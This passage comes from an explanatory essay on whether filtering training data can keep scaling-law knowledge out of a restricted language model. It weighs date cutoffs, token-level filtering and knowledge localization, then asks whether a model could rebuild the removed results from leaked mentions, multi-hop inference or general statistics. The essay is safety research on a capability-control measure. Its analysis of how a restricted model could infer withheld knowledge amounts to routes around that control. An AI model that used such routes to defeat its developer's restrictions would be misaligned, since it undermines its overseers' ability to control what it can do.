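| TypewriterLM | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Talkie | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

No historical model in the comparison leaked more than 0.1% of later events (one of 1,168) by the strict standard, or 0.9% by the relaxed one.

These rates are low partly because the models were bad at recalling even the events they were supposed to know. TypewriterLM recalled about one later event for every 34 earlier ones on the relaxed standard, after adjusting for the different number of questions. For talkie the ratio was about one to 59. A model with a better memory would probably reveal more of what had leaked into its corpus.

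Talkie's strict score of zero also shows that this kind of test can miss leaks. A thousand questions about individual events failed to reveal a leak that was obvious from a single question about 1936. Roosevelt's presidency came up constantly in later writing, so it had many more chances to get into the training data than most events on a timeline. A test for scaling-law knowledge could have the same problem, since a restricted model could fail every question about exponents and still have learned that bigger models do better.

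Luo and colleagues traced two leaks to the dates in library records. TypewriterLM had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The recorded date for a journal or other series can be the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s could pass as a work from before 1913. The researchers had already removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details, but they missed this error. Filtering by date should be easier than filtering by topic, because most documents are dated, whereas nothing marks which ones imply a scaling law.

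### Cutting by date instead of topic

A date cutoff could replace a topic filter. Kaplan and colleagues published their results in January 2020, so a corpus that ends in 2019 can't contain them. A more careful developer might stop at the end of 2016, because researchers at Baidu reported power laws in the errors of neural networks in December 2017. That would also exclude the transformer, which was introduced in June 2017. Either cutoff would remove every later tutorial, news story, investor presentation and default setting without anyone having to recognise them.

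Web text is also easier to date than old books. Crawlers, the programs that download web pages, record when they downloaded each page. A page downloaded in 2016 can't contain anything written later, though it may be older. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses these dates to train twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, so that the models can be tested on predicting past share prices without having been trained on what happened next. Each model was noticeably worse at predicting text from after its cutoff, as it should be if later text was kept out.

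Each DatedGPT model has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens. The chat versions with 2013, 2017 and 2024 cutoffs averaged 39.4, 40.1 and 41.8 across seven tests. Old web text therefore seems nearly as good as new web text for teaching general language skills, at least for small models. But every model got the same amount of text, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse a model would do with less.

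Hugging Face's figures for FineWeb give a rough estimate of how much text a date cutoff would exclude. Its crawls from 2013 to mid-2025 hold about 18.3 trillion tokens. Those up to the end of 2019 hold about 9.9 trillion, or 54%, and those up to the end of 2016 hold about 3.9 trillion, or 21%. These numbers are somewhat inflated, because the compilers removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so the same page can appear many times. Even so, the older text is a lot by the standards of 2022, when Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. But a developer who wants to train on as much text as possible would see the 2016 cutoff as a serious loss, since it excludes almost four fifths of the web text.

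Larger models with yearly cutoffs exist, but they don't show how much a cutoff reduces performance. Kelly and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens in chronological order and saved a copy at the end of each year. They argue that avoiding later text reduces performance very little. Their 2024 copy averaged 58.1 on seven tests of common sense and comprehension, against 69.2 for Google's similarly sized Gemma-3-4B. An early cutoff can't explain this gap, because the 2024 copy was trained on text from the whole period. Differences in training are a more likely explanation. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, had earlier built smaller models of the same kind with cutoffs going back to 1999.

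The obvious drawback of a 2016 cutoff is that the model would also know nothing of the following decade's medicine, software or politics. Giving it a search engine would fix that, but would also let it look up scaling laws. A developer could instead add selected later sources, such as medical journals, and run a topic filter only on those. The filter would then have far less text to check, and most of it would come from places where people seldom discuss training runs.

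A date cutoff also has to cover the later stages of training, when developers turn a raw model into an assistant, usually with example conversations that people or other models wrote recently. Yan and colleagues avoided recent text by building their examples from each year's web pages. A language model turned each page into questions and answers using only words from that page and a short list of grammatical words, such as pronouns and conjunctions, and a program rejected any output that broke this rule. Luo and colleagues used a similar rule for TypewriterLM's answers. Levine and colleagues instead had a modern Claude model grade talkie's answers. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote its answers like numbered-list articles, a style it can't have learned from text written in 1930.

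### Removing tokens instead of documents

Date cutoffs avoid the need to recognise relevant text by discarding most of the corpus. Token-level filtering instead tries to make topic filters much more precise. It would let a developer delete the sentence about language models from Kaplan's biography and keep the sentences about physics.

Rathi and Radford tested this by trying to remove medicine while keeping biology. They needed a classifier that could judge each token in context. No suitable training data existed, so they made some with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a language model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. They chose about 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that showed weaker signs, so that it would cover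 a phrase such as "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". Finally, they trained a much smaller model to reproduce the labels across the whole corpus with less compute.

The filter can treat a flagged token in two ways. It can leave the token readable without training the model to predict it, or it can replace the token with a blank. Replacing tokens breaks up the surrounding text, but it worked better at keeping medical knowledge out of the model.

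The study's models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model trained with blanked-out tokens did as badly on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Filtering out whole documents instead reduced the equivalent compute by a factor of only about 30. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their biology scores fell slightly, and their scores in subjects unrelated to medicine hardly changed.

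Loss changes slowly with compute, so a factor of 7,000 matters less than it sounds. As a rough estimate, Kaplan and colleagues' formula, with its exponent of 0.050, implies that cutting compute by a factor of 7,000 raises the loss by about 56%, while cutting it by a factor of 30 raises the loss by about 19%. That is still a large difference, but loss is an average, like the biology test scores, and a model could do badly on it and still have learned one short rule.

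The method also depends heavily on accurate labels. The best classifier disagreed with the sparse autoencoder's labels on about 11% of tokens. When Rathi and Radford added random errors to the labels, even a small increase made the filter much less effective. They found that a poor classifier could still work if they set its threshold to remove far more text, because a large enough model could relearn the wanted subjects from what was left. However, the model then performed worse in all areas. A developer building a large model might accept that for a weapons topic, but would find it harder to accept for code.

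For scaling laws, the main benefit would be fewer false positives. A filter that removes single sentences can flag text more readily, since each mistake removes a sentence instead of a document. That should help with biographies, news stories and the methods sections of finance papers. It wouldn't help much with a bare default setting, because a token classifier would have no more evidence for flagging it than a document classifier would. Rathi and Radford also warn that their trend might reverse, because a sufficiently capable model could learn from the few examples the filter misses. Their largest model, at 1.8 billion parameters, is too small to rule that out.

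### Collecting the knowledge in one place

Knowledge localization deals with missed text more directly. The developer trains on everything, including the unwanted material, but steers knowledge of that material into a small part of the network, then deletes that part.

Shilov and colleagues call their version Selective Gradient Masking. They reserve a few of the network's components, and the parameters in them, for the unwanted subject. When the model trains on text labelled as unwanted, only the reserved parameters can change. For a portion of the text labelled as harmless, the training program switches the reserved parameters off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. On all other text, both parts are active and can change. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

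The method is supposed to tolerate labelling errors because, by the time the model trains on unwanted text that nobody labelled, the reserved part already holds related knowledge, so most of the learning happens there as well. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring how strongly different texts changed each part of a trained network.

They first tested it on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. In one run, they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part of the model, it was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, equivalent to less than 1% of the unlabelled text. An ordinary filter with the same recall would have let the model train on all of that text with nothing removed afterwards. For their largest model in this test, with 64 million parameters,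 the percentage stayed at or below 2% even with 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was lower than in the smaller models.

If that carried over to scaling laws, the hypothetical filter with 90% recall would do better than the one with 99% recall. If leakage were 2%, the 10,000 documents it missed would teach the model about as much as 200 would under ordinary training. The developer would also not have to discard any harmless text, though the model would lose some useful knowledge because whatever it learned from mislabelled documents would disappear with the reserved part.

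Spanish is unusually easy to separate, because most of its words don't occur in English stories. The Wikipedia experiment was more realistic. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and a second, strictly filtered model that also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The localized model was worse at biology than both, and better at the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered model. It needed about 5 or 6% more compute than ordinary training to reach the same general performance. It relearned biology after 92 million tokens of further training, as many as the strictly filtered model needed.

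A single training run also produces two models, one with the reserved part and one without. This would suit Millidge's plan for a specialised copy that helps with safety research, since the developer could keep the complete version for trusted staff.

The evidence so far comes from small models, and Shilov and colleagues measured only loss, not whether a model could answer questions or complete a task. They also note that 3.7% is probably a larger share than a real unwanted subject would have. Scaling-law text is certainly much rarer, and there might be too little of it to build up a distinct store of knowledge. Reserving parameters for all of machine learning would solve this, but would make the subject harder to separate cleanly. Machine learning overlaps with statistics and programming, which the developer wants to keep, and the title of *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage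 in Unlearning* (2026) suggests that removing knowledge does more harm when it is entangled in this way.

Unlabelled text also has to resemble the labelled text for the reserved part to absorb it. A blog post about Chinchilla that the labelling missed would probably be similar enough. But a training script with a default of 10.5 tokens per parameter looks much more like other code than like a paper on scaling laws, so the model would probably store what it learned from the script with the rest of its programming knowledge, which the developer would keep.

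## Whether a model can piece the results together from indirect mentions

The text most likely to get past a filter, such as a default setting in a training script, does not state a scaling law. To infer a law from such text, a model would need out-of-context reasoning, which means drawing a conclusion from facts that are spread across the training data and do not appear in the prompt.

### Inferring a pattern that nobody wrote down

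In *Connecting the Dots*, the founding study of this kind of inference, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could recover censored knowledge from hints left elsewhere in its training data. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on five kinds of text, each made up of many small observations of something hidden. They then asked the model directly about the hidden thing, and it had to answer without first working anything out in writing.

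| Task | Training text | Hidden information | GPT-3.5's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances from "City 50337" to known cities | Which city it is | Named the city 56% of the time |
| Coins | Single coin flips | How biased each coin is | Low accuracy, but answers usually showed which coin it had trained on |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless name | The function's definition | Defined most of the simple functions |
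| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs of two unnamed functions | Which two functions | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden zeros and ones are odd or even | The hidden values | Gave the right values 80% probability on average |

In the locations task, every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden one, so no single distance identified it. GPT-3.5 was trained on about 5,000 statements for each hidden city and no questions about its name. The model could still identify the city more often than not, and could usually pick out the local food.

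The functions task is the closest to inferring a scaling law, because the model must also find a formula that fits pairs of numbers. GPT-3.5 handled unusual constants, such as in x + 883, but struggled when it had to find a multiplier and a constant together. A scaling law has a multiplier, a fractional exponent and a floor, and the measurements used to fit it are noisy. The training text was also much more helpful than the web text left after filtering would be, because about 5,000 examples were relevant to each question, all in similar formats and all using the hidden function's name.

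Mentions of scaling that survive filtering would have no such label to mark them as observations of the same thing. Treutlein and colleagues designed the mixture task to test what happens without labels, and GPT-3.5 did poorly on that task.

One explanation of the successes is that GPT-3.5 had already learned a great deal about Paris, and training only attached a new name to that concept. Even if that is right, filtering might still fail, because a restricted model would probably learn what a power law is from other subjects and would then only have to connect the concept to neural networks.

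It is unclear whether larger models are better at piecing results together from indirect mentions. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both. But *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) reports that larger models were worse at extending what they had learned to new properties when the amount of added training data was fixed. Longer pretraining improved this ability, so model size and longer pretraining had opposite effects on it.

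Treutlein and colleagues thought in 2024 that the models of the day were unlikely to piece together indirect mentions in ways that mattered for safety. Researchers have since found more striking cases. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports on a model that was trained on insecure code and then described its own code as insecure, and another that was trained on nineteenth-century bird names and began to answer as if it were still that century. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies a related inference, in which a model uses facts from earlier training to interpret later examples. But all these experiments used training sets concentrated on one kind of text, whereas a filter leaves scattered mentions among other text.

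Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, came closer to testing a perfect filter. They trained small models on chess games in which nobody ever gives check, then showed them positions with the king under attack. Although these models had never seen a reply to check, they ranked the human player's move first among the legal replies in 65–68% of games, against 68–71% for models trained on ordinary games. Learning that a reply is compulsory was harder. A related model, which saw replies to check in its input but was never trained to predict them, put about half its probability on moves that ignored the check. A restricted model might likewise learn what sensible training runs look like without learning the rule behind them.

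### Joining separate facts

A model could also reach a scaling result by combining two facts stated in its training data. If one surviving page gives Chinchilla's size as 70 billion parameters and another says it was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the model could divide the two to get 20 tokens per parameter. Researchers study a similar ability with two-hop questions, such as asking when someone's closest friend was born, where the model first has to recall who the friend is.

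Models are surprisingly bad at combining two facts they learned separately. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models recalled each fact perfectly but did no better than chance on questions that combined two of them, unless they could write out the steps or both facts had appeared in the same document or prompt. They could answer without writing out the steps when one of the facts was a real one learned in pretraining.

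In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models answered 97% of questions about single facts but only about 1% of two-hop questions, which require combining two facts. The researchers then added text that combined facts about some of the people. Two-hop accuracy rose to as much as 76% for those people and stayed at 1–2% for everyone else. The models seem to have learned particular combinations rather than a general ability to combine facts.

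Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, saw the same failure in a standard transformer when the linking person or thing had not appeared in any two-hop example. They designed a network that avoided this failure when trained only to predict answers. When they trained this network to predict every token, as language models normally are, its accuracy rose and then fell.

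A modest-sized model may fail to combine facts even when they are all in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt gave three people's birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another. Answering the question required combining one birth year with one statement. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens, scored about 50% at best, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of background text to the prompt removed most of that advantage.

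The largest commercial models do much better, at least on real facts. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2025) asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions, while GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% and 3.9%. Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. The Gemini figures could be too high, because Google doesn't let users switch off that model's reasoning and Greenblatt may have missed some of it.

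Gemini 3 Pro also got 89% right on questions that only required adding two recalled numbers. Working out Chinchilla's ratio is a similar calculation, so a strong model that recalled both numbers could probably do it without writing out the steps.

The reason models combine real facts so much better than invented ones is still uncertain. A likely explanation is that real facts appear in many contexts, often together, while each invented fact appears in a narrow range of sentences. If so, leftover facts about scaling would be more like the invented ones, because the filter would have removed most of the pages where the scaling facts appear together.

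### Reasoning in writing

Most of these failures depend on requiring the model to answer immediately. In ordinary use, a model can write out its reasoning and recall one fact at a time, first the friend's name and then that person's birthday. When Greenblatt put the necessary facts in the prompt as lookup tables and repeated the question, Claude Opus 4.5 followed chains of two and three facts perfectly even without written reasoning.

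A restricted model that can write out its reasoning could therefore list every language model it remembers, with whatever sizes, token counts and scores it can recall, and look for a pattern much as a person would. It wouldn't need to have inferred anything during training, so the two-hop failures are weak evidence of what it could do with time to think.

A model that reasons in writing still can't write down numbers it never learned, so its success depends on which facts it remembers from the filtered data. Written reasoning has one advantage for the developer, because people or other programs can monitor it more easily than reasoning inside the network.

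### How often a fact must appear

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text and found a sharp threshold in the share of biographies needed for a model to remember them. With 1.28 million biographies, a 410-million-parameter model remembered almost none of the facts when the biographies made up 30% of its training text, but 80% of them when the share was 40%. More training hardly helped below the threshold. In a run with fewer biographies, a 70-million-parameter model was trained on each one about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none.

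Gu and colleagues explain this as a problem of limited space. Suppose a model of capacity M has a loss on web text of C + A/M^α. A little more capacity spent on web text then reduces the loss at a rate of αA/M^(α+1). The same capacity spent on a fact reduces the loss in proportion to f, the fact's frequency in the corpus. Training favours the fact only when it offers the larger reduction, so the threshold frequency follows a power law of its own:

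f_threshold ∝ 1/M^(α+1)

The measured α was about 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283, but the observed exponent was 1.152. With the observed exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times rarer. Popularity thresholds for Wikipedia facts also fell with model size in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, though at different rates.

This gives a way to estimate a filter's effect. A filter that removes 98% of the mentions of a fact makes it 50 times rarer, so a model would need to be about 30 times as large to learn it as easily as before. If the filter removes only 90%, the model would need to be about 7 times as large. These figures are extrapolated from experiments with small models and invented people, but they suggest a filter that works for today's model may fail for a later, larger one.

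The result also fits the data-poisoning research described earlier, where roughly the same number of planted documents was enough to poison models of different sizes. If developers increase training text in proportion to model size, the number of copies needed to reach Gu and colleagues' threshold falls by only about 30% for each tenfold increase in size. A fixed number of leaked documents is then about as dangerous in a large corpus as in a small one.

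But counting explicit statements isn't enough. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) continued training an English-trained model on Persian text from which they had removed 500 facts. In one version, they deleted every sentence that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as a scientist and their field. In another, they deleted every sentence that mentioned the scientist at all.

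The cleanest comparison uses facts that the model got wrong in English, so it could hardly have carried them over into Persian. After training on the full Persian text, it chose the right answer from five similar options for 32.1% of these facts. Deleting the direct statements lowered that to 30.1%, and deleting every mention of the subject lowered it to 24.4%, about the same as for a model with no Persian training. Oji and colleagues think the model picked up the missing facts from neighbouring sentences. The model was small, at 572 million parameters, and the effect is a few percentage points, but it suggests that a developer who cuts one sentence about scaling from a page and keeps the rest may not remove the knowledge.

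A better model may also learn more from a small amount of leaked text. Marosi and Antal trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a corpus with 97% of the text about the programming language Rust removed. It predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, against 76% for an unfiltered model. Once they restored the Rust text, the model closed half of that gap with 2.1% of the tokens the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. In their chess and web-text experiments, the model needed less and less training to regain a skill as it improved at everything else.

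The saving was much smaller for arbitrary information. When the researchers taught a 7-billion-parameter model the capitals of countries after withholding them, a shuffled list took 12 times as many tokens as the true one. General knowledge evidently helps a model learn facts that fit the rest of its corpus. A constant such as 406.4 fits with hardly any other text, unlike the claim that larger models predict better.

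### Fitting a law to five published models

Suppose a restricted model has memorized the sizes and training token counts of five well-known language models, all listed in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper. The models' developers never published losses for all five on the same text with the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), so the losses below come from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. This makes the exercise easier than it would be in practice.

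| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Calculated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 | 2.05 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 2.00 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 1.99 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1.94 |

The table alone suggests that the other models were too big for their training data, since Chinchilla is the smallest and has the lowest loss.

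The formula is another matter. It has five unknown constants, and five exact losses would just about determine them, but losses rounded to two decimals don't come close. Both of these formulas reproduce every loss in the table:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

L = 1.50 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 21.5/D^0.147

With Chinchilla's computing budget, the first formula gives an optimal model of about 33 billion parameters with 93 tokens per parameter, and the second gives about 20 billion parameters with 236 tokens per parameter. The first formula uses the published constants. It gives 93 instead of the familiar 20 because the Chinchilla team's fitted formula disagrees with the team's other two methods, which is one of the problems reported in the later replication attempt. The effect of size is especially hard to detect because it accounts for only 0.04 of the variation between these models. A formula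 with no term for size comes within 0.02 of every loss.

Real losses would make this worse. If one developer's tokenizer packs 10% more text into each token, an equally good model's loss per token is 10% higher. On a loss of 2, that is a difference of 0.2, about four times the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. A reader would need to know how much text each token covers to correct for this. Different training and test texts also change the loss floor, and a better training method can lower the loss without changing the model size or data.

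A table of models from one developer would avoid most of these problems and might be more useful than a hundred scattered mentions. But it usually reveals only part of the scaling law. If every model in the family trained on the same amount of text, the table can show how loss falls with size, but a reader can't distinguish the effect of data from the loss that would remain at any scale. If every model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, size and data rise together, so nobody can separate their effects. The reader would get a good curve for loss against compute but no evidence that 20 was the right ratio.

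People have fitted scaling laws across developers with more data. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto published what they call observational scaling laws, fitted to about 100 public models without new training runs. They used scores on standard tests instead of losses, and let the rate at which compute improves ability differ between model families. This method recovers a general relation between compute and ability, but it needs comparable scores for many models, and a decent filter would remove those scores.

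### Which layers would come back

A model would almost certainly recover the most general part of scaling-law knowledge from indirect mentions, namely that loss falls predictably with more parameters, data and compute. This fact takes little inference, is consistent with much of the model's other training data, and appears often enough to exceed any plausible threshold for learning it.

It is less certain that a model could work out the shape of the curve. A capable model that remembers one good table and can reason in writing could probably find that a power law with a floor fits the data. A model with only scattered mentions would more likely notice diminishing returns but be unable to tell which kind of curve they follow.

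The exponents and constants are the results a model is least likely to infer. It might memorise them from a page that the filter missed, but that page would state them directly, so the frequency threshold would apply. Even a leak may not help much, because Kaplan et al., Hoffmann et al. and Gu et al. each found a different exponent for model size, and a model that had learned all three would still have to work out why they differ.

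The 20-token rule is easier to recover than the constants, because it can be calculated from Chinchilla's parameter count and its number of training tokens. Identifying Chinchilla as the model to copy requires more information. The ratio of tokens to parameters ranges from 0.5 to 20 in the table above, and many developers now go far beyond 20. A restricted model could easily recover a ratio that somebody once used and wrongly present it as the best one.

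Indirect mentions would restore only fragments of the measurement method. A training script might show a learning-rate schedule without showing that the schedule must match the length of the run, a requirement that Kaplan and colleagues were misled by overlooking. Such fragments may not help a model infer the rest. When Marosi and Antal taught a chess model to answer checks by knights, which can't be blocked, the probability it gave to legal moves rose from 57% to 90% in those positions but fell from 39% to 35% in positions where blocking was the only legal reply. A model that lacked the method would probably have to run its own training experiments to work it out.

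## The case that general statistics makes removal pointless

Some people argue that filtering is pointless because a capable model can use general statistics to rebuild the scaling laws whenever they are needed. Most of the mathematics behind these laws is older than language models, and fitting a power law is ordinary statistics. A restricted model needs statistics to be useful in medicine, economics or engineering, so its developer will leave statistics in the corpus. A model that has to run its own training experiments would therefore not start from nothing.

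It is easier to find supporters of filtering answering this argument than anyone defending it at length. Millidge, for example, concedes that a superintelligent AI might infer whatever the filter removed. The argument's premises are hard to dispute, but its conclusion doesn't quite follow, because someone who knows how to fit a curve still needs data to fit it to.

### Power laws before language models

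In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% with each doubling of the number already built. That is a power law with an exponent of 0.32. Economists have since found similar learning curves in many industries.

Statisticians later proved that some kinds of learning follow power laws too. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, considered how well anyone can estimate an unknown smooth function from n noisy measurements. With the best possible method, the error shrinks in proportion to n^−r, where

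r = p / (2p + d)

Here d is the number of input variables and p measures how smooth the function is. For p = 2, the exponent is 0.40 with one input variable, 0.14 with ten and 0.02 with a hundred. A statistician would therefore expect predictions on a problem as complicated as text to improve slowly with more data. But nobody knows the right p and d for language, and the formula describes the best possible method, which a given neural network may not match.

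In 1993 Corinna Cortes and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories extrapolated learning curves for neural networks. They trained classifiers on small sets of examples and fitted a curve in which the error falls toward a floor as a power of the number of examples. The curve let them predict which classifier would do best on the full dataset without training all of them on it. A filter for machine learning should remove their paper, but a corpus cut off at the end of 2016 could include it, along with the curve's shape and the idea of forecasting from small runs.

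Hilberg's hypothesis is a 1990 conjecture that each further character of a text adds less new information. It does not concern neural networks, and Hilberg based it on figures that Claude Shannon had published in 1951. Dębowski (2025) points out in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* that this evidence was thin. But researchers have since found the same pattern by running compression programs on much larger corpora in several languages.

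### Fitting the curve

A pure power law has the form L = k/x^a. Taking logarithms gives log L = log k − a log x, a straight line with slope −a that any statistics package can fit.

With a loss that has a floor, the analyst must first subtract the floor, E. In this invented example, the floor is 1.7.

| Data (relative) | Loss | Loss minus 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.70 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 2.70 | 1.00 |
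| 100 | 2.20 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.95 | 0.25 |

The last column halves with every tenfold increase in data, so the exponent is 0.30. Someone who ignored the floor and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the losses would get an exponent of 0.09. That line predicts a loss of 0.98 for a million units of data, but the true curve gives 1.73.

An analyst who doesn't know the floor can try many values and keep the one that makes the line straightest. This works well for short forecasts but can leave the floor very uncertain. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) fitted such a curve to the lowest loss at each level of compute and got a floor of 2.01. Adding one measurement from a smaller budget lowered the estimate to 1.78, and adding two lowered it to 1.68. All three curves came close to the loss of a larger run left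 out of the fit.

Theory doesn't settle the value of the floor either. The unpredictability of text sets the floor, and *Multiperiodic Processes* (2023) notes that most researchers suppose this unpredictability is above zero, whereas Hilberg proposed that it is exactly zero.

### Deriving the exponents from text

The argument against filtering would be much stronger if a model could work out the exponents from text alone, without training any networks. Two recent theories make this partly possible.

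Dębowski starts from Zipf's law, an old observation that the second most common word in a text appears about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. Suppose that each sentence in a text answers one of infinitely many yes-or-no questions, and that the frequencies of the questions follow a similar pattern. A reader can only guess the answer the first time a question comes up, but knows it from then on. After t sentences, the reader has met most of the questions that come up more often than once in t sentences. The remaining errors come from rarer questions, whose combined frequency falls as a power of t. If the reader can remember only the answers to the n most common questions, the error falls as a power of n instead.

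This toy model produces power laws for both data and model size without any machine learning. The exponents depend on a single number, h, which describes how fast the new information in a text accumulates:

data exponent = 1 − h

size exponent = (1 − h)/h

Compression programs give an h of about 0.8, so the exponents should be 0.20 and 0.25. Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.095 and 0.076. Dębowski notes that the estimates come from corpora of very different sizes. Another likely reason for the gap is that Kaplan and colleagues' formulas have no floor, which lowers the fitted exponent, as in the invented example. Hoffmann and colleagues included a floor, and their exponents of 0.28 and 0.34 are too high for the theory. Dębowski's more general theorem sets only upper limits on the exponents, but when h is 0.8 those limits are also 0.20 and 0.25, and Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents exceed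 them. Either the estimate of h is wrong or one of the theorem's assumptions fails for real models.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) gets much closer for the data exponent. Its derivation uses two measurable properties of a corpus.

1. Tokens that are n places apart are statistically related, and the relation weakens as n^−b.
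2. When a reader can use the previous n tokens, the uncertainty about the next one approaches its floor as n^−g.

In a corpus of P tokens, random noise is about 1/√P. A model can detect the relation between two tokens n apart only while n^−b is larger than the noise, which limits it to distances of about P^(1/2b). By the second property, the loss therefore approaches its floor as P^(−g/2b). The derivation assumes that the model quickly learns to use the tokens within that distance well, so that most of the remaining error comes from those further back.

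For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, the researchers measured g as 0.325 and b as 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. They trained models on both corpora, and the losses fell at about the predicted rates.

This is the best evidence that a scaling exponent can follow from general knowledge, but it has limits. The researchers needed trained language models to measure g accurately. An earlier team used a compression program instead and got 0.23, but on different text. The theory covers only the case where data is the bottleneck, and the tests reached distances of only a few tens of tokens. The theory also doesn't give the multiplying constants, which Cagnetta and colleagues expect to vary between network designs.

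Cagnetta and colleagues describe their theory as the first to predict such exponents for modern language models. It appeared six years after Kaplan and colleagues' measurements. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) mention in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that, while they were working on the paper, AI models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. A restricted model that was equally good at mathematics might find a derivation like Cagnetta and colleagues' fairly easy, even though theirs took six years to appear.

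### The best use of a computing budget

Given Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the compute-optimal split between model size and data follows from calculus. The budget requires that 6ND = C, and replacing D with C/(6N) leaves N as the only unknown:

L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

A larger model reduces the second term but increases the third, because less compute is left for data. At the lowest loss the derivative with respect to N is zero, which gives

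αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The developer should therefore enlarge the model until α times the size penalty equals β times the data penalty. Solving for the two quantities gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens correspond to a budget of 5.88 × 10²³ operations, so C/6 is 9.8 × 10²². With the published values (A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), G is 1.34 and the exponent for N is 0.28/0.62, or 0.452. The best model for this budget has 32.5 billion parameters and trains on 3.0 trillion tokens. As a check, the size penalty (0.108) times 0.34 and the data penalty (0.132) times 0.28 both equal 0.037, as they should at the optimum.

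So the formula in the Chinchilla paper gives an optimal model less than half the size of Chinchilla, trained on more than twice as much data. *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication attempt by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI, explains why. The table applies the same calculation to three sets of constants.

| Constants | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
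|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 32.5 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
| Published, before rounding | 41 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| Refitted in the replication | 73 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |
| Chinchilla as trained | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Rounding accounts for the smaller part of the gap. The replication team found more precise values in comments in the paper's source file, where β is 0.2849. Rounding it to 0.28 raises the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

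The larger part comes from a mistake in the fitting. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over their training runs instead of summing them. The result was so small that the fitting program stopped before finding the best values. The replication's refit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

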